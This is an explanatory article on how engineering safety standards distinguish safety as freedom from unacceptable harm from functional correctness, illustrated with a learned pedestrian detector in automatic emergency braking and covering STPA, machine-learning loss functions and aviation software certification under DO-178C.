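# Safety as freedom from harm versus functional correctness in engineering standards, and how each applies to AI components

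## What standards mean by safe and by correct

Engineering standards that deal with safety generally define a system as safe when the risk that it will injure someone or damage something is low enough to accept. Functional correctness is a different property, which a component has when it does what its written specification requires.

Safety and correctness often go together. A lift door that closes exactly as its designers specified usually does not crush anyone. But a component can have one without the other, and this happens more easily when it has learned its behaviour from data, because its task is hard to specify and some of its outputs will be wrong.

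A car with automatic emergency braking can illustrate all the terms. A camera films the road ahead, and a trained model searches each image for pedestrians. When the model's output indicates a pedestrian in the car's path, a controller applies the brakes.

### From harm to safety

Most of the terms come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, a short guide for people who draft standards. ISO and IEC are worldwide federations of national standards bodies. The guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. If a car hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian's broken leg and the dent in the car's bonnet are both harm.

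A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a car that fails to brake for a person in front of it. An AI model's failure to detect that person is a possible cause of the hazard, as a broken wire or a worn brake would be.

Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The guide breaks the probability down into how often people meet the hazard, how often a hazardous event then occurs, and the remaining chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. Suppose a person steps into the car's path once in 1,000 hours of driving, the system fails to brake on one such occasion in 1,000, and in one in ten of those failures neither the driver nor the pedestrian avoids the collision. The car then hits someone about once in 10 million hours. The model's error rate affects only how often the system fails to brake. Driving more slowly would lower the severity of the harm, and probably make collisions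 easier to avoid, without any change to the model.

No design eliminates all risk, so a definition of safety needs a threshold. ISO/IEC Guide 51 calls this threshold tolerable risk, the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society", and treats "acceptable" as a synonym for "tolerable". It then defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". This is weaker than the popular reading of safety as protection from all hazards, which the guide describes as a misunderstanding. The guide advises drafters to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet" so that nobody takes the name for a guarantee.

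Safety is therefore a property of a system in its environment. IEC (2004), an introduction to the IEC's own safety standard, states that nobody can determine safety without considering the whole system and its environment. For example, the same pedestrian-detection model, with the same errors, poses a different risk in a warehouse truck moving at walking pace than in a car on a fast road.

### Five standards compared

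Standards vary this chain, and the variations change what an engineer has to look for. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), the Indian edition of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, reprints the main definitions from IEC 61508. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) sets out the definitions in ISO 26262, which covers road vehicles, and UL 4600, which covers autonomous ones. The US military's standard is MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (Department of Defense, 2012).

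| Standard | What safety means | Harms that count | Level at which engineers judge risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 (2014) | Freedom from risk that is not tolerable | Injury or damage to health; damage to property or the environment | Each hazard |
| IEC 61508 (2010) | Freedom from unacceptable risk | Same as Guide 51 | Each hazardous event |
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Absence of unreasonable risk | Physical injury or damage to persons only | Each hazard |
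| MIL-STD-882E (2012) | Freedom from conditions that can cause the harms in the next column | Death, injury, occupational illness; loss of or damage to equipment or property; environmental damage | Each hazard |
| UL 4600 | Acceptable risk after mitigation, as the safety case defines it | Injury or death of people or animals; damage to property or the environment | The whole vehicle and its support systems |

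If the car brakes for a shadow and a van dents its rear bumper, hurting nobody, no harm has occurred under ISO 26262. UL 4600 treats the dent as a loss, and the safety case (the structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use) has to account for losses of that kind. Guide 51 permits either choice, since a committee may apply it to people alone. In IEC's 2004 introduction, damage to property or the environment mattered only where it led to people getting hurt, but the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 counts such damage as harm in its own right. Koopman and Widen would extend the list of losses further.

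Unlike the other definitions, the military one does not mention risk. Read literally, it would mean that no vehicle is safe. However, the procedure in the same document allows some risk to remain. Engineers assign each hazard a severity category and a probability level, reduce the risk as far as cost, schedule and performance allow, and then ask a designated authority to accept what remains. The most severe category includes hazards that could result in a death or a monetary loss of $10 million or more.

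The last column can matter more than the wording of the definitions. Suppose engineers identify 200 hazards in a car and limit each to one injury per 10 million hours of driving. Each hazard meets its limit, but the car as a whole may injure someone every 50,000 hours. Koopman and Widen observe that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require quantifying the net risk of the whole system, whereas UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up the risks for the complete item. UL 4600 also has a weakness, because the people who write the safety case define what "safe" means in it, which gives them considerable latitude.

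### Specification, verification and validation

A system or component is correct if it meets its specification, the written statement of what it must do. A simple specification for the pedestrian model might require it to report every person standing or walking in the car's lane, between 5 and 60 metres ahead, in daylight, within 0.3 seconds.

Verification means checking whether a component meets its specification. To verify the model, engineers would run it on recorded drives in which people have marked the pedestrians, and count the required reports that were late or missing. If the model passes, it is functionally correct, at least on those recordings.

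Validation is the check that engineers specified the right thing, in this case that a car whose model meets the requirement would avoid hitting people. Comparing the model with the requirement can't show this. Engineers have to look at streets, accident records and the rest of the car, and they may find that the requirement leaves out wheelchair users, people who have fallen over, and the hour after sunset.

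The Department of Defense uses both terms in its instruction to "verify the implementation" and "validate the effectiveness" of measures that reduce risk. For a braking system, this is close to checking correctness first and harm afterwards. The match is not exact in general, because engineers also validate products against needs unrelated to harm, such as comfort or speed. Machine-learning developers use "validation" to mean testing a model on labelled examples held back from training, which is closer to what the safety standards call verification.

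### Functional safety

Functional safety is protection that depends on a device doing its job at the right moment. The IEC introduction gives the example of an electric motor that might overheat. A sensor in the windings that cuts the power in time provides functional safety. Insulation that withstands the heat guards against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it does not have to respond to anything. The car's camera, model and brake controller belong to functional safety, but a bonnet that gives way under a pedestrian's body and a low speed limit do not.

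The IEC's informal definition of functional safety covers only the protection that people get from equipment "operating correctly in response to its inputs". This definition connects harm to correctness, because an analysis of harm produces the requirement, and engineers then check whether the equipment meets it.

In one example, a machine has a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which people lift to clean the blade. Hazard analysis identifies what could injure them and defines a safety function: once the cover has risen by 5 millimetres, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. Risk assessment then considers how bad the injury could be, from a bruise to an amputation, and how often people lift the cover. This determines how reliably the safety function must work, which IEC 61508 expresses as one of four safety integrity levels. The interlock in this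 example gets level 2.

The levels correspond to amounts of risk reduction. IEC (2022), in a set of slides on the standard, assigns level 1 to safety functions that divide the risk by more than 10 and up to 100, and level 4 to those that divide it by more than 10,000 and up to 100,000. If an accident would otherwise kill one person about every ten years, a level 1 function with a reduction factor of 80 would make it happen about every 800 years, but it would be just as severe. Developers must also work more rigorously at higher levels. ISO 26262 has a comparable scale, which engineers apply by considering severity, exposure and controllability (roughly, the chance that somebody can still avert the harm).

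IEC uses "correctly" in that definition to mean more than agreement with a written specification. Its list of sources of dangerous failure includes incorrect specifications and omissions from the safety requirements, as well as broken hardware and software errors. An interlock that stops the blade in one second, exactly as specified, is dangerous if a hand can reach the blade in half a second.

ISO 26262 defines a hazard more narrowly, as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. Malfunctioning behaviour means a failure or behaviour the designers did not intend. Koopman and Widen point out that this definition assumes a system will be safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent, including the measures for reducing risk. This assumption causes no problems when the designers have foreseen the dangers, but when they have not, a component can hurt people without malfunctioning.

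### Two entries in a list of software qualities

The software quality standard ISO/IEC 25010 divides product quality into characteristics and sub-characteristics. The 2011 edition did not include safety as a top-level characteristic, which arc42, a reference site on software quality, criticized. ISO/IEC (2023) added safety as a characteristic with its own sub-characteristics. Functional correctness falls under a different characteristic, functional suitability, so a product can rate well on one and badly on the other.

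The introduction to Guide 51 similarly states that drafters should distinguish the role of quality from the role of safety. It adds that a standard may still need quality requirements so that products consistently meet the safety requirements. On this view, correctness supports safety but is not the same thing.

In ISO/IEC 25010, correctness means that a product gives accurate results, which is not quite the same as meeting its specification. It is part of a broader characteristic, functional suitability, which arc42's *ISO/IEC 25010* defines as the degree to which a product provides "functions that meet stated and implied needs". For example, people who buy a car with automatic braking expect it to treat a person on crutches as a pedestrian without having to say so. If the AI model fails to detect people on crutches because its specification left them out, it meets the specification but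 not this implied need.

The narrower sense is more useful for comparing correctness with safety. If correctness includes meeting unstated needs, a dangerous gap in the specification can count as incorrectness, which makes it hard to ask whether a correct component can cause harm.

### Four combinations

A component can be correct or incorrect in the narrow sense, and either way it may or may not cause harm. All four combinations can occur under the pedestrian model's specification.

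Usually the model is correct and the result is harmless. For example, a woman crosses the lane 40 metres ahead in daylight, the model detects her after 0.2 seconds, and the car stops.

Suppose a car's detection model is specified to report people who are standing or walking. A man crouches in the lane to pick up his phone, so the specification does not require a report. The model makes none, and the car hits him. The model's output is correct but harmful, and a tester who compares it with the specification will find no error. ISO 21448, a companion standard to ISO 26262, calls such gaps functional insufficiencies.

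Harm can also follow a correct detection. Suppose the model detects a pedestrian, the car brakes hard, and a van following too closely hits it from behind. Rewriting the model's specification would not help much, since the problem is how the car and the traffic around it respond to the detection. Koopman and Widen list a US recall of a driving automation system whose developers had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. The software did what they intended, but the recall treated the behaviour as a safety defect.

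An incorrect output often harms nobody. Suppose a woman is walking in the lane 50 metres ahead of the car, and the model reports her two seconds late, breaching the 0.3-second limit. At 30 kilometres per hour, the car travels about 17 metres in that time. That leaves about 33 metres to stop, which is far more than it needs.

At 100 kilometres per hour, the car covers about 56 metres in the same two seconds and reaches her before the report arrives. This is incorrect and harmful, although the model, the image and the error may be the same as before. Only the car's speed has changed, and the model's specification does not cover speed.

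Each of the four combinations describes a single occasion, but safety is judged over many. A late report that hurt nobody at 30 kilometres per hour may be good evidence of an unacceptable risk. One collision does not prove a system unsafe, because the standards count a system as safe if its remaining risk is acceptable. To judge whether the car is safe, an engineer has to know how often each combination occurs in the conditions where people will use the car, and how severe any resulting harm is.

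### Why a learned component makes errors

The pedestrian model is a learned component, meaning a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, together with the code that runs it. Developers collect many road images, people mark the pedestrians in them, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output agrees with the marks on as many images as possible. The resulting model contains no rule that describes a pedestrian. The Bureau of Indian Standards text describes functions of this kind as "less specification-driven and more driven by observation of the data". It adds that people find it difficult to explain such a function's behaviour or guarantee its performance.

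The code that runs the model multiplies and adds numbers, and engineers can review it as they would any other program. This code can be free of bugs while the model misses a person standing in plain view. A search for programming errors would not find the cause, because the error came from the training.

Developers expect some such errors. Their images are a sample of the world, and the model is likely to get an important case wrong if the sample leaves it out. More data does not automatically fix this. According to the same text, reinforcing a model with frequently observed cases can steer it away from rare ones that are just as real. Some images also contain too little information for anyone to interpret correctly, for example because a parked van hides most of the person or the camera faces a low sun. Standards bodies have started to put this expectation of errors in writing. arc42's *ISO/IEC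 25059*, on the quality standard for AI systems, reports that the standard's drafters changed the definition of functional correctness because such systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". IEC is also adapting its safety vocabulary. The voting draft of a new edition of the IEC 61508 definitions, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), includes terms for artificial intelligence.

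No camera model is therefore likely to meet a requirement to report every pedestrian. Developers can instead specify a rate, for example that the model must report at least 99 per cent of the pedestrians in a given set of test images. Under that requirement, a model can miss a pedestrian and still be correct. A model that misses 10 pedestrians in 1,000 meets the requirement whether those people were 6 or 60 metres from the car.

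## The view that safety is the absence of harm

Engineers in the system-safety tradition would not call a pedestrian-detection model that misses 10 people in 1,000 safe or unsafe until they knew what car it would control. The tradition grew out of work on the first American intercontinental missiles in the 1950s, which had an unacceptable number of accidents. Nancy Leveson of MIT, its leading advocate, remarks in *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems* that these accidents could not be blamed on pilots because the missiles had none. Engineers had to look for causes in the design of the whole system.

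### Why a component cannot be safe by itself

In *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?*, a column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson (2020) writes, "Software cannot catch on fire or explode." It only outputs bits, which do damage when they control something physical. She compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded mall. The gun, its reliability and the pull of the trigger are the same in both places, and only the safety differs. Her engineering example is the guidance software that worked safely in the Ariane 4 rocket but led to the loss of an Ariane 5.

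On this view, engineers can trace a system's hazards to the behaviour of its parts, but they can't show that the system is safe by checking each part separately. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) contrasts safety with weight. Engineers can weigh a machine's pieces separately and add up the results, because each piece weighs the same on the bench as in the machine, whereas safety depends on how the parts affect each other. For example, a flight simulator at the University of Graz has the same pedals as the certified aircraft, but only the simulator's pedals keep breaking. Its software leaves out the small dip of the nose that pilots feel as a real aircraft stops, so they brake harder and longer, which stronger pedals wouldn't correct.

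Leveson also separates safety from reliability, which a component has if it keeps performing its specified function under specified conditions. She calls the two "different system properties and sometimes even conflicting". A chemical plant can be reliable but unsafe if it meets its production target every day while polluting the land around it. The two properties can conflict in a car that limits its speed to 30 kilometres per hour whenever dirt covers the camera. This car delivers its normal function less often than one that keeps driving normally, but it probably hurts fewer people.

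In the automotive paper, Leveson lists three ways in which correct software can still be unsafe, all of which the braking car can illustrate. The specification may require something dangerous, such as full braking for every obstacle, even when a van is close behind. It may omit something necessary, such as a requirement to detect people who are crouching. Or the software may do more than the specification requires. For example, a model that detects every real pedestrian may also detect the people pictured on the side of a bus as pedestrians, if the specification doesn't forbid it.

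In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) defines safety as freedom from the losses that matter to the people with a stake in the system. This is stricter than the ISO/IEC guide's definition because it leaves out tolerable risk. She argues that most people would not call a bank account secure because it had only an "acceptable" number of break-ins a month. She would keep safety as an ideal and measure how close a system comes to it. But somebody still has to decide whether a car that falls short of the ideal may be sold, and that decision requires a threshold for tolerable risk. Elsewhere in the paper, she writes of "unacceptable losses", which brings a threshold back into the definition too.

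She is motivated partly by distrust of calculated risk. In her Communications of the ACM column, she reports that virtually every accident she has examined involved a system whose probabilistic assessment had ruled the accident out. This is a serious warning about such assessments, but accidents alone can't show how often the assessments were right.

### From losses to constraints

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), Leveson's method for finding hazards, treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, either a person or a computer, sends commands to a process, receives feedback, and keeps a model of the process's state. Leveson considers a wrong model the most common cause of unsafe commands. A driver who doesn't see a pedestrian has a wrong model of the road, as does a brake controller whose detector wrongly reports an empty lane.

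STPA starts with losses, which Leveson and Thomas let include anything a stakeholder finds unacceptable, from a death to a failed mission or a damaged reputation. It can therefore cover more than harm. Analysts then name the hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss in worst-case surroundings. At a nuclear plant, the hazard is the escape of radioactive material, because the designers can control that but can't control the wind or the position of the nearest town. For a car, "the car does not keep a safe distance from people ahead" is a hazard, but "brake failure" is not, because it names a component and a cause. Analysts then turn the hazard into a constraint on the whole car, which must keep a safe distance from people ahead.

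Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and which feedback comes back. They take each command in turn and ask how it could produce a hazard. There are four ways:

| What the controller does | Example for the brake command | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Omits a command that safety requires | No braking with a person 15 metres ahead | The car hits the person |
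| Gives a command that creates a hazard | Full braking for a shadow, with a van close behind | The van hits the car |
| Gives a command too early, too late or out of order | Braking begins a second after the last point at which it would have sufficed | The car hits the person at a lower speed |
| Stops a command too soon or continues it too long | The brakes release while the person is still in the lane | The car rolls into the person |

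The handbook describes these four categories as provably complete, but analysts can still overlook a situation that belongs in one of them.

*Safety and Security Analysis of AEB for L4 Autonomous Vehicle Using STPA* (Sharma, Flores and colleagues, 2019) applies STPA to the automatic emergency braking of a self-driving car. It lists both collisions and injuries to passengers from the braking itself, so its hazards include the car coming too close to an object and braking so hard that it hurts the people inside.

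Finally, analysts work backwards from each unsafe command to its possible causes. The controller may break down, follow a bad rule or a bad instruction from another controller, or use a wrong model of the process. Analysts also look for safe commands that the brakes or other equipment fail to carry out. This step depends heavily on the analysts' imagination. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure, partly to help newcomers who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

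### One unsafe command for a learned detector

For the omitted brake command, the unsafe action, stated with its context, is that the controller does not command braking when the car is travelling at 50 kilometres per hour and a person is in the lane within 30 metres. The context describes the actual road, while the controller's estimate of the road belongs in the explanation of why it did not command braking.

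In one possible explanation, the camera takes ten images a second, and the controller brakes only after the model has detected a person in five images in a row, to avoid braking for shadows. A woman stands half in shade, and the model misses her in every fifth image. The controller's count reaches four and resets to zero each time, so it never brakes, although the model detected her in 80 per cent of the images. The model can still pass its 99 per cent requirement if few people in the test images stand in half shade, and the controller does exactly what its designers specified.

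The analysis constrains both parts. The controller must brake once the model has reported a person in four of the last five images. The model must not miss any one person within 30 metres in more than two of any ten consecutive images. Together these guarantee a brake command within one second, because any ten consecutive images will include five in a row with at most one miss. The car covers about 14 metres in that second, which leaves 16 metres for stopping. That is roughly enough for hard braking on a dry road but not on a wet one, so the car also needs a constraint on its speed.

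A 99 per cent detection rate could not support this reasoning, because it does not show whether the misses are spread across many people or repeatedly involve the same person. However, developers cannot guarantee that a learned model will never break the new constraint. They can only estimate how often it will. The more sensitive controller will also brake for more shadows, which increases the danger from the van behind. STPA reveals this conflict but does not resolve it. Leveson and Thomas call it a worst-case method rather than an average-case one, so engineers have to get the frequencies from another source.

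Applications of STPA have often left out the learned component. Sharma and colleagues assumed that the brake would receive predictions of where surrounding objects were going, and that all components worked correctly. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers and found that most analysed only the system in operation. Only two also modelled its development, and none analysed the inside of the learned model.

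Qi and colleagues propose DeepSTPA, an extension of STPA that treats developers as controllers whose decisions can also be unsafe. For example, a developer of an emergency brake trained by trial and error might write an incomplete reward function, the score that training is meant to raise. Tracing hazards back to such decisions seems useful, since a diagram of the moving car would not show who left wheelchair users out of the training images. DeepSTPA also examines the model's internal layers, but some of its remedies there are general advice, such as adding variety to the training data. Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as more comprehensive than STPA, but slower and more expensive. They give no count of hazards found or injuries avoided to support these ratings.

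The evidence for STPA has a similar gap. The STPA Handbook states that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and more, at lower cost. But STPA's developers wrote the handbook, and finding more scenarios does not by itself mean fewer injuries.

### Why average error leaves out harm

Machine-learning developers usually aim for a low average error, whereas STPA looks for worst cases. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) examined whether a low average error makes a system safe. He defined safety as the reduction of both the risk and the uncertainty of harmful events. An unwanted outcome counts as harm only if its severity exceeds some threshold. Risk is the expected severity when the probabilities are known. Uncertainty means that the probabilities are unknown because people lack knowledge they could in principle obtain.

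Training normally minimises this quantity, called the empirical risk:

(1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

Here m is the number of training examples, x is an image, y is the correct answer, and h(x) is the model's answer. The loss L penalizes the difference between the two answers, for example with 1 for a missed pedestrian and 0 for a correct report. "Risk" in this formula means average prediction error, but in the safety standards it means the probability and severity of harm.

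The loss depends only on the model's answer and the correct one, not on how far away the person was or how much harm the mistake caused. Imagine two models that each miss 10 pedestrians in 1,000, so both have an average error of 0.01. One misses people 60 metres away, whom the camera will photograph many more times before the car arrives. The other misses people 6 metres away. If engineers score the harm of a distant miss as 0.01 and a near one as 1, the average harm is 0.0001 for the first model and 0.01 for the second, a hundredfold difference.

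Varshney suggests that the loss may need to depend on the input x as well. But a model's developer can't set those losses alone, since in a car, for example, they depend on its speed, its brakes and the traffic. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, add that machines such as self-driving cars have too many possible outcomes for anyone to list them all and assign each a loss.

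Better weights would not remove the uncertainty. If no training image shows a person lying in the road, the sum has no term for that case to weight, and the model's response will depend on the assumptions built into its design. The car may also meet conditions that differ from those in the training images. A good average describes results over many cases, but a hospital may use a model on only a few patients, for whom the results could be much worse.

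One of Varshney's remedies is to choose the model that does least badly across a range of possible conditions, which is similar in spirit to STPA. Another is to let the model decline to answer and pass the case to a person. Varshney warns that a model's confidence is unreliable where it has seen few examples, so rare cases should go to a person however confident the model is. In a car there is no time to consult a person, and Varshney and Alemzadeh note that decisions made in milliseconds need something more like a dead man's switch, which stops the machine.

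Varshney considers average error a sufficient target for choosing news stories or compressing video, where mistakes do little harm and data is plentiful. The definition of safety has a weakness, because it requires engineers to reduce uncertainty without giving them a way to decide when they have reduced it enough.

Habli (2024), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, includes a threshold in the definition of safety: "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". This is close to the ISO/IEC wording, with the important addition of "use", which Habli takes to include the equipment around the model, the people who work with it and their reasons for relying on it. If a hospital is short of staff and doctors stop checking a diagnostic model's suggestions, the risk rises even though the model has not changed. Habli also asks to whom a risk is unacceptable, and what other considerations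 affect that judgment. Since freedom from such risk is rarely certain, developers should explain in a safety case how confident they are and why.

Habli and Leveson differ slightly on what counts as a hazard. Habli's example of a hazard is misclassifying a "slow down" sign in fog, which would be a cause of a hazard in Leveson's STPA. Engineers who list the misclassification as the hazard will probably try to improve the classifier. If they list "the car enters the bend too fast" instead, they may also consider using a map with speed limits.

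### Safety as things going right

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel rejects defining safety by harm. As Leveson quotes him, the older approach, which he calls Safety-I, aims for "as few things as possible" to go wrong. His alternative, Safety-II, aims for as many things as possible to go right. He argues that if safety means that nothing happens, it is hard to see how anyone could measure an improvement. He also holds that success and failure come about in basically the same way, so people should study ordinary work, including the adjustments that keep it running.

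Leveson replies that "going right" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies what must not happen. Engineers distinguish a system's goals from the constraints on how it may reach them. A factory can raise its output, so that more goes right, while giving its workers repetitive strain injuries. She also points out that an uneventful day may be partly due to luck, because slightly different circumstances could have produced an accident. To measure safety, she would have engineers show how they have eliminated or controlled each hazard instead of counting events. She considers Safety-I a caricature, since engineers have worked for decades to prevent accidents before they happen.

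The reply refutes Safety-II's definition of safety as things going right. A detection rate counts things going right, and it can rise because the model detects more people who were never in danger. But Hollnagel's advice to study ordinary work can still be useful without that definition. Recordings of uneventful drives might show that drivers often brake before the automatic system does, which would be worth knowing before removing the driver. Leveson herself accepts that a few aspects of Safety-II may be useful in limited ways.

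### What a component supplier can promise

Companies that sell parts raise a practical objection. A supplier may sell a pedestrian-detection model to five carmakers, but it doesn't control the cars' brakes, their speeds or the roads they are driven on. If safety is a property only of the finished car, the supplier seems unable to promise anything about it.

Leveson's own method provides most of an answer. In the automotive paper, Leveson has engineers control hazards at the system level where they can and pass the rest down as constraints on subsystems. A supplier can promise to meet such a constraint under stated conditions. For the pedestrian model, the supplier might promise no more than two misses in any ten images of a person within 30 metres, in daylight, at up to 50 kilometres per hour. The supplier would also estimate how often the model will fall short of this, and should disclose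 known weaknesses, such as difficulty detecting people who are lying down.

A supplier can do much of the safety analysis before it knows the buyer. Sharma and colleagues, one of whom worked for a software supplier and another for a chipmaker, deliberately did their analysis without referring to an existing design. They wrote down their assumptions, derived technical safety requirements, and then compared the requirements with an actual vehicle to find the gaps.

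The carmaker has to check that the assumptions hold in its own car. If it keeps the controller that waits for five reports in a row, the car may never brake even when the model meets its constraint. If a later update raises the top speed to 80 kilometres per hour, the promise no longer applies to the car. Leveson warns that combining parts from separate contractors creates new ways for hazards to arise, even when each contractor has done good work.

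The objection still has some force where suppliers can't foresee how their product will be used, because a promise with narrow conditions is easier to keep but helps fewer buyers. A supplier testing its model before delivery also has no finished car in which to look for harm. It can only check the model against the constraint and its stated conditions, which is a test of functional correctness.

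## The view that a component need only meet its requirements

Like the supplier of the pedestrian model, suppliers of aircraft software have to check their product before anyone can look for harm in the finished machine. For decades, aviation regulators have accepted that a program does its part for safety if it meets its requirements, and they have made other engineers responsible for getting those requirements right. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011), John Rushby, a computer scientist at the California research institute SRI International, describes this arrangement and asks why it should work.

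### Where the safety analysis stops

Aircraft engineers start with what the whole aircraft has to do, such as controlling its flight and managing its fuel, and ask how each function could fail. A function can stop, work wrongly, or do something nobody intended, and stopping is often the least serious. They then change the design to remove each hazard or make it rarer or less severe. For example, they may add equipment that detects and puts out fires in the cargo hold. They then have to analyse the new equipment, because it could fail during a fire or cause trouble when there is none.

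Engineers continue the analysis down through systems and subsystems until they reach parts whose internal design they no longer examine for safety. They write requirements for these parts and insist that the maker meet them. In slides on the same subject, Rushby calls such parts widgets, and the rule for them is "just build them right". Software counts as a widget, so DO-178B, the 1992 guidelines for airborne software from the American standards body RTCA, is "about correctness, not safety". Its 2012 successor, DO-178C, kept the same basic approach.

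DO-178C does not spell out why software that follows it should be safe. In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the missing argument for NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They found that its premises are purely about correctness but its conclusion is partly about safety. They consider inferring safety from correctness unjustified in general but justified in aviation, where a separate process supplies the requirements. If those requirements include everything that safety needs from the software, then meeting them is enough for the software to do its part.

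This approach works only if the safety engineers and the programmers keep talking. Suppose the requirements for a fuel program do not specify how to treat a tank's sensor readings while a pump is running, and the programmers decide to ignore them. That may be harmless, or it may hide a leak. DO-178C requires developers to report such additions, called derived requirements, so that the safety engineers can check whether they are harmless. Holloway and Graydon doubt that safety engineering and programming can remain separate processes as more of an aircraft's functions move into software.

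Aviation regulators, like Leveson, judge safety at the level of the whole machine. The FAA certifies only complete aircraft and engines because, as Rushby explains, many dangerous situations come from unexpected interactions between supposedly separate systems. The aviation view adds a division of labour, in which specialists in hazards write the requirements and programmers who know little about accidents can still do their part well.

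The division also gives programmers requirements they can check. A developer can show on a test bench that a fuel program opens the right valve at the right moment, but showing that the program will cause a catastrophe less than once in a billion hours would take about 114,000 years of testing.

### Severity categories and assurance levels

Engineers put each possible failure into one of five categories by how severe its effects would be. The more severe the effects, the rarer the failure has to be. The category also sets the assurance level of any software that could cause the failure, and that level determines how many of the objectives in DO-178B or DO-178C the developers have to meet.

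| Category | Effect on the aircraft | Limit per flight hour | Assurance level | Objectives in DO-178B | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Prevents continued safe flight and landing | 10⁻⁹ | A | 66 | 71 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or a crew too burdened to work reliably | 10⁻⁷ | B | 65 | 69 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or extra work for the crew | 10⁻⁵ | C | 57 | 62 |
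| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or extra work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D | 28 | 26 |
| No effect | None | None | E | 0 | 0 |

A limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour means one failure in a billion hours. The regulations require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", without giving a number. Advisory material explains that nobody should expect such a failure in the life of all aircraft of one type, and offers the 10⁻⁹ figure as an aid to engineering judgement. A separate rule forbids any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

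Most objectives require evidence about how developers wrote and checked the software. For example, developers have to document their requirements and trace each one to the code and the tests. For some objectives, people independent of the developers must do the checking.

One demanding objective at level A is to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program opens a valve only when a tank is low and a pump is running, testers must show this for both conditions. They must derive the tests from the requirements, then measure how many of the code's decisions the tests have exercised. Rushby points out that, besides testing the code thoroughly, this forces the requirements to be almost as detailed as the code and exposes code that no requirement calls for.

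### Where one in a billion comes from

One of Rushby's two derivations of the catastrophic limit starts with a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. Each aircraft has 10 systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in 10 ways, so there are 100 kinds of catastrophic failure. If the fleet is to have no more than about one catastrophe in its life, each kind may occur at most once in 10 million × 100 hours, or one billion hours.

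The other derivation starts with the accident record of the generation of aircraft before software became widespread. Those aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Dividing that rate among the same 100 kinds of failure again gives one per billion hours for each. A new aircraft that met the limit would therefore be about as safe as the old ones.

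In both derivations, engineers set a target for the whole aircraft and then divided it among the hazards. This avoids the problem of the car that misses its overall target even though each of its 200 hazards meets its limit. However, the division depends on its assumptions, and fleets have grown. If 2,000 aircraft of one type flew the same hours and every kind of failure occurred at exactly its limit, the fleet would have about 20 catastrophes in 33 years. Regulators have kept the figure anyway, and Rushby notes that recent aircraft have a better safety record than the one used in the calculation.

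### Why more checking should mean fewer failures

The scheme's limits are failure rates, but its objectives concern correctness, and developers of more critical software have to meet more of them. Rushby asks how meeting more objectives could make failures rarer. Nobody has shown that meeting 66 objectives instead of 57 lowers the failure rate from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹.

In their reconstruction, Holloway and Graydon found that everything level A adds to level B serves to increase confidence. The additional objectives require stronger evidence that the software does what level B already requires, without changing what the software must do.

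Antonia Bertolino and Lorenzo Strigini, and separately Bev Littlewood, proposed an answer around 2000. As Rushby presents it, assessors should ask how likely the software is to be perfect, meaning it will never cause a safety failure however long people use it. Perfection is stricter than correctness in one respect, because it is relative to the requirements the software should have had rather than those it was given. A fuel program that exactly follows a bad pumping schedule is correct, but it is not perfect if the schedule can starve an engine.

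People need only accept that a given program might be perfect, and that more checking makes this more likely. One way to picture the probability is to imagine all the programs that similar teams could have written for the same job with the same amount of checking. The probability of perfection is the fraction of those programs that contain no dangerous fault.

A program can fail only if it has such a fault, so the chance that it fails on a given occasion is

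P(failure) = P(fault) × P(failure, given a fault)

If assessors have only upper limits for the probability that a program contains a dangerous fault and the probability that a faulty program fails when needed, multiplying them gives an upper limit on the chance of failure. Suppose 1 in 1,000 programs developed in a certain way contains a dangerous fault, and a faulty program fails at most 1 in 1,000 times when it is needed. The chance of failure is then at most 1 in 1 million. If stricter checking reduces the share of faulty programs to 1 in 10,000, the limit falls to 1 in 10 million. Evidence of correctness can therefore support a claim about how often software will fail, even if nobody has measured a failure rate.

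Industries differ in how much they rely on each of the two probabilities. Nuclear regulators assume that the software in a reactor's protection system has a fault, so they set P(fault) to 1. Developers then have to run enough random tests to show that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. If the regulators accepted that good development reduces P(fault) to 1 in 10, developers would only have to show that it fails on fewer than 1 in 100 demands, which takes far fewer tests.

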